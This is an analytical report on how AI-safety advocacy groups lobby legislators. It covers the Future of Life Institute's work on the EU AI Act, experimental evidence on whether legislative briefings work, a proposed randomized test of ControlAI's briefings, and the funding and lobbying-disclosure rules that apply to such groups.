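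The institute pointed out this gap in its response to the Commission's consultation in August 2021. It asked for the Act to cover general-purpose systems and for a wider ban on manipulative AI. Its European staff met officials and politicians, published a briefing on general-purpose AI in 2022, and ran a website and newsletter on the Act's progress. Many people in Brussels used the website and newsletter to keep up with the law, including some who did not share the institute's concern about extinction.

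Two bodies then had to agree on the text: the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament.

| Stage | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council, November 2021 | Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not, by itself, bring it under the Act |
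| Council position, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk rules for systems that others could use for high-risk purposes |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Separate duties for developers of foundation models, including risk reduction and documentation |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation duties for most models, and safety duties for the most powerful |

The Slovenian draft mentioned general-purpose AI but largely exempted its developers from the law. France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed duties for these developers that May. Arguments from the institute, other experts and governments themselves explain the Council's change better than the popularity of ChatGPT, which did not come out until the end of November. ChatGPT did make general-purpose AI much more prominent in the Parliament's negotiations the following spring.

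### Industry's campaign and the final rules

AI companies lobbied to keep most of the responsibility with the businesses that use their models. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not, by itself, a high-risk system. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. Their position was reasonable in part, since a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. But an effective law has to divide the duties between developers and the businesses that use their models, because those businesses cannot repair a flaw in the model.

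The greatest threat to the rules came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. France had changed sides by then. Its promising AI company, Mistral, was lobbying against strict rules, as was Germany's Aleph Alpha. The institute and many researchers and civil society groups campaigned against the proposal. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the two sides reached a deal in December.

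Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's introductory text lists problems of controlling AI among the systemic risks.

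The Act now covers general-purpose AI, which was the institute's main request. It partly meets the second, for a broader ban on manipulation. The Commission had proposed banning only subliminal manipulation, and the final ban extends to other deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. But the ban applies to harm to people and groups, not to the broader harm to society that the institute wanted covered. The Act contains nothing like the six-month pause in training the most powerful models that the institute had demanded in an open letter in March 2023.

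Similar wording is weak evidence of who influenced the final Act. Researchers at the institute had proposed defining general-purpose AI by its ability to perform "a range of distinct tasks", and the Act refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks". Negotiators may have used the institute's definition, but the Parliament's 2023 text had a very similar phrase in its definition of foundation models. That term came from Stanford University, where researchers had described models that others could adapt to a wide range of tasks.

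The institute also had many allies. The Future Society, a policy institute, worked on the same rules, and consumer organisations wanted developers to share responsibility. In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organisations, many of them more worried about discrimination than extinction, published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI must be covered by the Act. The two politicians leading the Parliament's negotiations, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, then had to defend the rules against three of Europe's largest governments. The institute's early and persistent work probably helped put the gap on the agenda, but the rules could well have passed without it.

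### The rules in late 2026

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

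In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to simplify the Act. Guilmain told the Canadian committee that the changes would extend deadlines and reduce the burden on smaller companies, and he took them as a sign that Europe had moved too fast. The main delay applied to the rules for high-risk systems rather than the duties on general-purpose models. The Canadian Press reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that she would invite leading AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow the development of frontier AI. The Act does not give her the power to order such a slowdown.

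### Testimony and amendments

In Ottawa, anyone can read what ControlAI asked for and how members responded. Guilmain could contradict Bourgon in the same hour, and Sari could get Leahy to admit that software is harder to control than uranium, which would not have been possible in a private briefing. In Brussels, much of the lobbying took place in private meetings, so it is harder to establish who said what. But each published draft shows what had changed, which makes it easier than in Canada to establish what became law.

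The difference in results does not show that seeking amendments is the better method. The Future of Life Institute had a bill to amend because the Commission had already decided to regulate AI. Canada's AI bill was dead when the ethics committee began its study, so even a member ControlAI had convinced had no government bill to amend. Advocates now have one in Bill C-34, though it deals with chatbots.

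The institute also asked for less than ControlAI does. Europe's rules let companies build more powerful models if they document, test and secure them, while ControlAI wants Canada to help stop superintelligence. Legislators can agree to testing without deciding whether extinction is likely, and the European rules attracted support from people who thought extinction unlikely. The institute had three years between the Commission's proposal and the final law, whereas ControlAI has been working in Canada for little more than a year.

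## Experiments on whether briefings move legislators

In the British, Canadian and European cases, nobody can observe what the same legislators would have done without a briefing. Researchers can estimate this better with a field experiment, in which they choose at random which legislators receive some information and then compare them with the rest. The two groups should start out about equally interested in the subject, and outside events such as the hacking incidents of summer 2026 would reach both.

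No published experiment seems to have tested briefings on superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from US state legislatures, where researchers have run one experiment on AI policy and several on lobbying about other subjects.

### Emails about AI policy

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment on AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices together with The Future Society, a policy institute that also worked on Europe's AI Act. Each office got one of six messages. There were three types of message, containing a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the organisation. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

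*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important as expert information* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives examples of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The expert messages offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. The researchers then recorded whether anyone clicked on the material, registered for a webinar for state legislators or attended it that December.

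Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Ethical messages worked as well as economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases, so they may amount to few additional offices. If 5% of the control group engaged and the three groups were the same size, a 34% increase would raise engagement to 6.7%, or 17 more offices in every thousand. Under these assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 8% to 60%, and the gap between 28% and 34% could easily be due to chance. This fits the researchers' conclusion that stories and expert information worked equally well.

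A click shows that someone in the office was curious enough to look, not that anyone changed their opinion or vote. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and a legislator who opposes regulation might attend a webinar to hear what the other side is planning. Schiff and Schiff use only the word "engaging" in their journal abstract, but they call the stories "persuasive" in their 2024 summary, and Schiff (2022) concluded in *Setting the Agenda for AI* that such stories can "influence legislators about AI policy". The experiment measured neither persuasion nor influence on policy.

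The experiment is still useful evidence about attention, which ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour considers harder to win than concern. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as campaigners would hope. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, which suggests that the members who most need outside information may be the least able to take it in. Neither version of the emails was about loss of control or extinction, so the experiment can't show how legislators would have reacted to those subjects.

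### Messages from constituents

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University has run two experiments that tracked how legislators voted. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes the first, in which Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one group. Bergan estimated that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. Legislators received an average of only three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

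An effect this large from three emails is somewhat suspect. If 60 legislators in each group were about evenly split on a bill, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the true effect could have been tiny.

Bergan's second experiment, with Richard Cole, covered all 148 Michigan legislators in 2011. Consultants phoned constituents, described a bill against bullying in schools, and connected supporters directly to their legislator's office. Bergan (2015) reported in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that legislators in the groups chosen for calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Setting the target at 65 calls rather than 22 made no difference. Bergan warned that the effect would presumably be smaller on a more prominent or divisive issue.

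These results bear more on PauseAI UK's method than on ControlAI's, because a call from a constituent mainly shows a legislator what voters want. Opinion polls can do the same. According to Washington Monthly, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about a spending plan in 2008 and sent the local results to a random half of the legislators. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. ControlAI also brings a poll to its meetings, but it is a national poll, so an MP learns less from it about their own seat.

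British MPs may also be harder to persuade by email. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,000 people, while a typical British constituency has more than 70,000 voters. ControlAI's mailing list has roughly 50,000 British subscribers, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, but their emails to legislators have produced few signatures.

### Briefings from a legislative staffer

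In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Adam Zelizer tested a briefing much more like a ControlAI meeting. He ran the experiment in an unnamed state legislature with part-time members and few staff. He selected 76 legislators and 16 bills meant to help military veterans, and randomly chose four of the bills for each legislator. A staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, then explained in person what those four bills would do and cost. Zelizer was himself the staffer, as he said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

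Zelizer compared each legislator's support for the four bills in the briefing with their support for the other 12. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, he estimated that the briefing raised cosponsorship by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 8.4.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who had often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor, and had little effect on those who had rarely done so. Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy would predict this, but the result also fits a theory of persuasion in which people believe information more readily when it comes from someone they agree with. Zelizer preferred the second explanation, and pointed out that the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which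 everyone had presumably heard of, as for those that did not.

One of the bills contained a serious drafting error. Legislators whom Zelizer had briefed on the bill were about 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer cautions against reading much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards, but the result suggests that his briefings gave legislators reasons to oppose a bill as well as to support it. An advocacy group would rarely give legislators reasons to oppose its own bill.

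He also had little competition, because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. British MPs, by contrast, hear about AI from companies, ministers, journalists and several campaign groups.

### Lobbyists in restaurants, offices and inboxes

Lobbyists have had less consistent results. Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues (2022), in *Social Lobbying*, worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided legislators into three groups. The firm invited one group to meet in a restaurant and another in their offices, and left the third alone. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy on social media.

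*When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, describes an experiment in California. Legislators lobbied in restaurants backed the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups. Office meetings seem to have had little or no effect. The restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's. One of the four researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner in a lobbying firm.

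*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) gives the Californian effect as 12 points. This figure may be an average across the restaurant and office meetings, or it may include legislators who were invited but never came.

The researchers found no effect from lobbyists in their own four experiments. The first was in the legislature where Zelizer had given his briefings a year earlier. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met 22 of the 24 legislators the researchers had assigned to him, while the caucus staffer gave the same information to other legislators. The other three experiments were in a large, well-staffed northern legislature, where lobbyists for colleges sent out research on education funding and asked legislators to tweet their support.

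The table gives the main results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where the published figures allow them.

| Experiment | Who made contact, and how | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan, New Hampshire | Constituents, email | Votes | +20 |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | Constituents, phone | Vote | +11 to +12 |
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | +5.0 (1.6 to 8.4) |
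| Grose and colleagues | Lobbyist, restaurant | Social media post | More than +25 |
| Camp and colleagues, first | Veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| Camp and colleagues, first | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | +4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| Camp and colleagues, second | College lobbyist, email | Tweet | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| Camp and colleagues, third | College lobbyist, email and post | Tweet | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
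| Camp and colleagues, fourth | Trade association president, email | Tweet | 0 |

### Why the results differ

Camp and colleagues think legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and trust a nonpartisan staffer more. This is plausible, and a 2020 experiment they cite is consistent with it: a phone call from an interest group's employee had no effect on legislators, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. But their own comparison is weaker than they suggest. Before adjustment, the staffer appeared to raise support by more than 10 points. Much of that gap arose because he had, by chance, been assigned more of the popular bills, and the adjusted effect of 4 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison also involves only one staffer and one advocate, so it can't separate the effect of their jobs from that of their personal skill.

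The experiments also tested different things. In the second and third, the college lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research to only some of them. The results therefore show that a research sheet added nothing to a request, but they don't show whether the request itself had an effect. In the fourth, the control group heard nothing from the trade association's president, but none of the 196 legislators in either group tweeted, which is compatible with no effect or with an effect of up to about 3 percentage points.

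In all four experiments, the lobbyists promoted proposals that someone had already written. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators are choosing subjects and drafting bills. A research sheet on a finished budget item also saves an office very little work. ControlAI saved Alex Sobel a great deal of work by giving him a bill with 42 sections, but none of these experiments tested that kind of help.

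Chance probably explains some of the disagreement too. A study of about 120 legislators can usually detect only a large effect, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the large estimates from New Hampshire and California may be too high. The null results are more informative in one respect, because the interval for the veterans' advocate excludes an effect as large as the 5 points Zelizer found for himself.

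That advocate is the closest match to ControlAI's staff, because he met legislators in person and openly wanted a particular result. His failure is some reason to doubt that such meetings have large effects, but not a strong one, since legislators already know roughly what they think about veterans, while most of those ControlAI meets know little about AI. Zelizer's own result is some reason for optimism about accurate briefings, provided members see the briefer as neutral.

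### What a 48.5% sign-up rate can hide

The effect of ControlAI's briefings is its reported sign-up rate of about 48.5% minus the share of legislators who would have signed if the group had only sent them the statement and asked. Legislators in the comparison must also receive the request, because they can't sign a statement they have never seen.

Suppose 200 legislators accept a meeting and 80 of them already favour regulating the most powerful AI. The numbers in this table are invented.

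| Legislators who accept a meeting | Number | Would sign if only asked | Sign after a briefing | Extra signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already inclined to agree | 80 | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| Others | 120 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 78 (39%) | 97 (48.5%) | 19 (9.5 points) |

ControlAI would count 97 signatures from 200 meetings, a rate of 48.5%. But 78 of the signers would have signed without a briefing, so the briefings would have produced 19 signatures, about one in five, and raised the rate by 9.5 points. If the group had approached 1,000 members to get the 200 meetings, that would be 1.9 extra signatures for every 100 members approached.

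The same 48.5% sign-up rate implies a much larger effect if fewer legislators would have signed on request. If only 10 of the 200 would have done so, the briefings would have raised the rate by 43.5 points. The real number is probably higher than 10, since dozens of ControlAI's supporters seem to have signed without a briefing, though the 48.5% already excludes them.

### An experiment that could settle it

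ControlAI can't meet every member at once, so it could choose the order at random. An outside researcher would list the members ControlAI had not yet approached and group them by party, chamber and past interest in AI. The researcher would then randomly assign half of each group to be briefed in the first year and half in the second. ControlAI could exempt from the random assignment a few people it urgently needed to see, as Camp and colleagues did with party leaders.

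At the end of the first year, the researcher would count how many members of each half had raised loss of control in Parliament. Whoever judged the speeches should not know which half the speaker was in. The count would have to include members who had ignored the invitation, because dropping them would mean comparing only the most interested members of the first half with everyone in the second.

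The drawback is that most members may decline a meeting, which would dilute the effect. Suppose there were 600 members in each half, 2% would have raised the subject anyway, and one in five accepted a meeting. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 3 points between the halves, which would require an effect of about 15 points on those who met ControlAI. By May 2026, there had been about one public statement on extinction for every eight meetings ControlAI held. Even if the meetings caused all of those statements, this design could easily miss the effect.

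A more efficient version would randomize only members who had accepted a meeting, with half meeting ControlAI straight away and half six months later. With 100 members in each group and the same 2% starting point, it could detect an effect of about 10 percentage points. But García Martínez's first 150 meetings took about 17 months, so 200 would take nearly two years at that pace.

Signatures need a separate test, because members on the waiting list would not yet have been asked to sign. ControlAI could send the statement to a random half of the members who accepted a briefing, two weeks before their meetings, with a plain request to sign. It could then compare the share of this half who signed before the briefing with the share of the other half who signed after it. Nobody would miss a meeting. Detecting the hypothetical 9.5-point effect would take about 425 members in each half, more than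 ControlAI is likely to meet at Westminster. But 60 in each half would be enough to detect a 25-point effect, and so to test whether the briefings produce most of the signatures.

Members would also talk to one another. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) found that legislators take cues from colleagues, so changing one member's mind can change others'. ControlAI relies on this when it asks each member whom to see next. If early supporters won over colleagues who were still waiting, the briefed and waiting groups would become more alike, and the briefings would seem less effective than they were. To limit this, ControlAI could stop asking for introductions to members on the waiting list. The researcher could instead assign whole circles of colleagues to the same period, although that would require more members to detect the same effect.

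The main drawback for ControlAI would be that it could not choose to approach the most promising members first. In return, it would learn whether its staff should spend their next hundred hours on introductory meetings or on helping existing supporters.

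## Funding, disclosure and independence

Few legislators can check the technical claims in a briefing themselves, so a wrong claim can persuade them, and they often judge claims by who supplied them. Critics of the groups that warn about AI have concentrated on the groups' donors. These critics tend not to separate three questions: who pays for a briefing, whether the public can find out, and whether the money or the group's own commitments distort what it tells legislators. A group may describe the evidence fairly or leave out whatever weakens its case, whether or not it discloses its donors.

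### What the groups publish about their money

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances* page. This included $26.7 million in grants to other organisations and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and drew on its reserves, so it has less need than most groups to please donors from year to year.

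Buterin has no role in the Future of Life Institute's decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given the institute money and sits on its board. The institute used to describe him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. It now stresses that he is one of five directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy, but he still has a vote. The institute refuses money from governments and AI companies, including Elon Musk's. Musk paid for its first grant programme shortly after it was founded.

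ControlAI discloses much less about its funding. It says it is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that can lobby without limit and does not have to name its donors. The group names none on its main web page or in its appeal for $50 million a year, though City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* identifies Tallinn as a backer. In the appeal, Miotti and colleagues invite individuals to give $100,000 or more and say they can't yet accept smaller donations. ControlAI therefore depends on institutions and rich individuals, and the public does not know most of their names.

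The $50 million would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, six to brief state legislators, and $16 million of advertising. It would also let ControlAI match its current British work in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions. Miotti and colleagues call the total a very rough estimate and think the right figure could be from $30 million to $80 million. They put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with this budget and 30% with $500 million, but acknowledge in a footnote that these probabilities come mostly from "gut feeling".

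A group that has to raise this much money has a reason to exaggerate its achievements. That incentive affects ControlAI's claims about its influence at least as much as its claims about AI. For example, the appeal credits a single employee in Canada with spurring several parliamentary hearings, although the evidence for this is weak.

PauseAI, the international network, directs readers to a list of donors and the amounts they gave. PauseAI UK accepts money from donors it does not name publicly. It asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else, and whether they have a major financial interest in AI. Its four-member board then decides whether to accept the donation. Joseph Miller, its director, would rather publish everything, but much of the money is offered on condition of anonymity. Some donors may work at AI companies and fear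 retaliation. The checks protect PauseAI UK from donors with hidden motives, but outsiders have to trust the board, which is made up of long-standing PauseAI UK members.

Some policy institutes are more open. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the date and size of each grant to Epoch, which studies trends in AI. The grants include about $48 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, nearly half of which came in October 2026. Coefficient Giving is a foundation that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Readers can easily see Epoch's reliance on one funder because it publishes this list, but a more secretive organisation could be just as dependent without anyone knowing.

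The Centre for Future Generations, a European policy institute, names its funders in its *Funding principles* and says that one of them has backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties. It refuses "primary funding" from governments and corporations, but accepts money for particular programmes from ARIA, a British government research agency.

### Industry's access and money

To show the competition ControlAI faced, lgonza and a co-author counted the AI industry's meetings with British ministers between October 2024 and December 2025. They found at least 530, including 314 with ministers in the technology department. In that department's meetings on AI, the industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. ControlAI had about one documented meeting with a minister in any department.

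The authors, who have ties to ControlAI, use these figures to argue that it deserves more funding. They acknowledge that ministers' meetings and briefings for backbenchers are not directly comparable, that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and that nobody publishes records of MPs' meetings. The figures are also inconsistent, since 28 non-industry meetings and a ratio of 8.7 to one imply about 244 industry meetings, not 314. The authors may have counted meetings for one figure and organisations for the other.

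The official descriptions are so short that it must also have been difficult to decide which meetings were about AI. A minister who met Google may have discussed a data centre, online safety or jobs. But the imbalance is too large to be explained by a few misclassified meetings. Such imbalances are also not unusual. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) reports that under the previous government, 92% of the business department's meetings were with corporations and 2% with civil society.

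Companies can also use this access to argue against new rules. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found industry mainly argued that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". Industry's arguments can be selective too, and ministers hear them more often.

Technology money also reaches politicians through organisations that are not technology companies. The Tony Blair Institute, which urges governments to adopt AI quickly, has received gifts and pledges of more than £250 million from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle. In Parliament, outside organisations can pay for the staff of all-party parliamentary groups, informal groups of MPs and peers interested in a subject. Sponsors of the group on AI have included Microsoft and several large accountancy firms.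 All-party groups must register substantial outside support, so the public can trace it more easily than a private briefing.

### Lobbying rules in four places

Britain's register of lobbyists misses nearly all the lobbying in the British cases. It covers only consultants who lobby on behalf of paying clients. They have to name those clients but not the people they lobby, as the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists noted. People who lobby for their own employer do not have to register, and neither does anyone who contacts only backbenchers and peers. Staff at ControlAI and Google therefore do not have to register when they brief an MP.

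Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) estimates that at most 4% of the lobbyists in ministers' meeting records are on the register. The anti-corruption group used records from 2020 and calls the result inconclusive because the data are hard to match. The true figure is still probably low, since most lobbyists work in-house. The group's policy director, Duncan Hames, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that 18 of the 22 lobbying registers the OECD had examined cover in-house staff.

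Ministers have to report their meetings on official business, and departments publish the list every quarter (Transparency International UK, 2024). The descriptions of these meetings give little detail. In the second half of 2025 they averaged 11 words, and one of the most common was "to discuss the industrial strategy". Entries in Scotland's lobbying register, which covers face-to-face lobbying of members of the Scottish Parliament, including by in-house staff, averaged 118 words. The register exempts many organisations with fewer than ten employees, and ControlAI, with 9 to 15 staff, has been close to that threshold.

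In July 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises the government on standards in public life, proposed a much broader lobbying register. All organisations that lobby the government, including charities and campaign groups, would have to report their contacts and explain how they are funded. According to Spotlight on Corruption, the commission also suggested raising the maximum penalty from £7,500 to £75,000. Unlock Democracy's *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying rules* (2026) quotes the commission as calling the present system "wholly inadequate".

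The Ethics and Integrity Commission pressed for faster reform in October in its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*. On 24 November, the Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (Geoghegan, 2026) that the government had still not responded.

If ministers accept the proposals, ControlAI would have to register its contacts with Downing Street and disclose its funders. Its meetings with backbenchers and peers would remain unregistered, because the new register would cover only lobbying of the government. Spotlight on Corruption wants Parliament to consider how to record lobbying of its own members, starting with party leaders and frontbench spokespeople.

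Canada already requires lobbyists to report their meetings with MPs and senators every month, and the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada counts help with "developing" a bill as lobbying. The public register shows which legislators ControlAI's Samuel Buteau contacted in February 2026. Miotti and colleagues claim that he met more representatives that month than any other lobbyist. Readers can check this claim against the register, but they could not check a similar claim about Westminster.

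In Canada, an employer has to register only when its staff's lobbying passes a threshold, so a small group's early meetings can go unrecorded. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada (2026) reports that the commissioner lowered the threshold in a July 2025 bulletin, and she now wants Parliament to make registration the default. The Commons ethics committee, which also held the hearings on superintelligence, is reviewing her proposals. According to openparliament.ca, one witness told the committee that the OECD had scored Canada's lobbying rules at twice the average of 62 countries.

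The European Union is stricter about donors. A non-profit on its Transparency Register must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget. Registration is voluntary in theory, but lobbyists need it to meet commissioners and the politicians leading work on a law. Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings with lobbyists.

In the United States, organisations whose lobbying exceeds certain thresholds must report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on. They do not have to name the legislators they met or, in most cases, their donors.

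| Legislature | Must a group's own staff register to lobby ordinary members? | Must the group name private donors? | Must a member disclose a free draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | No | No | No clear duty |
| Canadian Parliament | Yes, above a threshold | No | No clear duty |
| European Parliament | In practice, to meet members leading on a law | Yes, large ones | Only the member leading on a law |
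| US Congress | Yes, above a threshold | Usually not | Probably not |

### Registering a free speech or bill

ControlAI invites any interested parliamentarian to "table our bill". A member who accepts gets a free bill that specialist lawyers would charge thousands of pounds to write, while a speech written for them at no charge would be worth a few hundred pounds.

British MPs must register gifts and benefits worth more than £300 that relate to their work, and larger donations in kind. Read literally, these rules might cover a bill drafted for an MP free of charge. In practice, MPs usually treat speech notes, amendments and drafts as information, like a charity's leaflet. They register outside help when it replaces something they would otherwise have paid for, such as a researcher on secondment. ControlAI's draft bill fits neither category well, because it helped Alex Sobel far more than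 a leaflet would but was available to almost any MP.

Canada's code for MPs counts a free service as a benefit, so it is also unclear there how to treat a draft supplied by an advocacy group. The US Congress exempts written information from its gift rules, and a model bill probably qualifies. The European Parliament comes closest to requiring disclosure. The member who leads its work on a law has to list the people and organisations that contributed to the report, but other members who propose a group's amendment do not have to disclose its source.

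In most legislatures, the public learns who wrote a text only if the group or the member chooses to say so. ControlAI published its bill under its own name. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reported that three congressional offices had accepted his group's edits to their AI bills, but he would not name the offices because doing so would be "a serious breach of DC norms". None of the bills passed, but if one had, the public would not have known that an advocacy group had helped to write it.

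Asking members to name any outside organisation that drafted a bill or amendment for them would be more practical than making them register every useful email, which would produce a long list that few people would read. The disclosure would take one line on the published text and apply equally to ControlAI, Google and a trade union.

### Disputes over the groups' funding

Critics say a handful of rich people fund much of the concern about AI risk, and they are largely right. Tallinn backs ControlAI, helps run the Future of Life Institute and gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025. GovAI, a policy institute in Britain, has received most of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Conflict of interest*. The groups also fund one another. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI's American organisation.

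Shared funding matters most when a legislator takes agreement between groups as confirmation. Two of the four organisations in the House of Lords Library's January briefing, RAND and the Center for AI Safety, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. They may well have reached their views separately, but peers could not have learned from the briefing that they shared a funder.

Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz was another early investor. A cynic might think they want rules that Anthropic can afford and its smaller competitors can't. That motive could explain a donation to a group that supports licensing or compulsory audits. It doesn't explain backing ControlAI well, since a ban on superintelligence would probably make Anthropic shares worth much less.

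Donors probably influence the debate more by choosing which groups to fund than by telling those groups what to do. Their funding is a subsidy much like the one Hall and Deardorff describe, and it can affect what legislators hear without changing any campaigner's opinion. Green-Lowe's group wanted compulsory audits of the most advanced models, not a ban, and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. In 2025 he warned that it would close within 30 days because its usual donors had turned it down. The donors may have had good reasons, but the decisions of a few foundations would determine how often Congress heard the case for audits.

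Philanthropists have also paid for people to work inside legislators' offices. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows can do far more than visiting lobbyists because they draft questions, advise on bills and see what lobbyists send. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that fellows work for their host offices. This reasonably answers the charge that the foundation was giving orders, but a programme funded by people worried about catastrophic risk may still attract applicants who share that worry. Technology companies had similar access. Politico later reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had helped to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress.

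In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the US attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations had tried to shape American AI policy without registering as foreign agents, and he singled out GovAI, a British institute. Under American law, the duty to register depends mainly on who directs the political work, not on where the money came from, and Cruz produced no public evidence that a foreign government was directing GovAI. The accusation is also an awkward fit because most of the institute's money came from an American foundation. The same question could arise about ControlAI, which began in London and had personally briefed 18 members of Congress by early 2026. ControlAI could answer much of the question by naming its donors and explaining who controls its American branch.

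In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. It wanted to know whether Musk was funding them, which Encode and The Midas Project denied. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk owns a competing AI company and Encode had filed a brief opposing OpenAI's planned restructuring. But it also demanded Encode's communications about a Californian AI safety bill, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. A small group that expects to hand over its messages about a bill may decide not to lobby on it. The subpoenas also make it easier to understand why some donors want anonymity.

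The complaint about secrecy is strongest against Public First Action, an American 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and puts accountability and transparency at the top of its AI policy agenda. Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it influence federal elections. Public First Action has also passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but have to name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that this $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whose names voters can't find out.

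Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right about Washington, but a group that demands openness from AI companies should expect people to hold it to a higher standard. Anthropic's gift raises a separate problem, because its size doesn't show whether the company sincerely wants regulation or wants rules that suit it better than its competitors.

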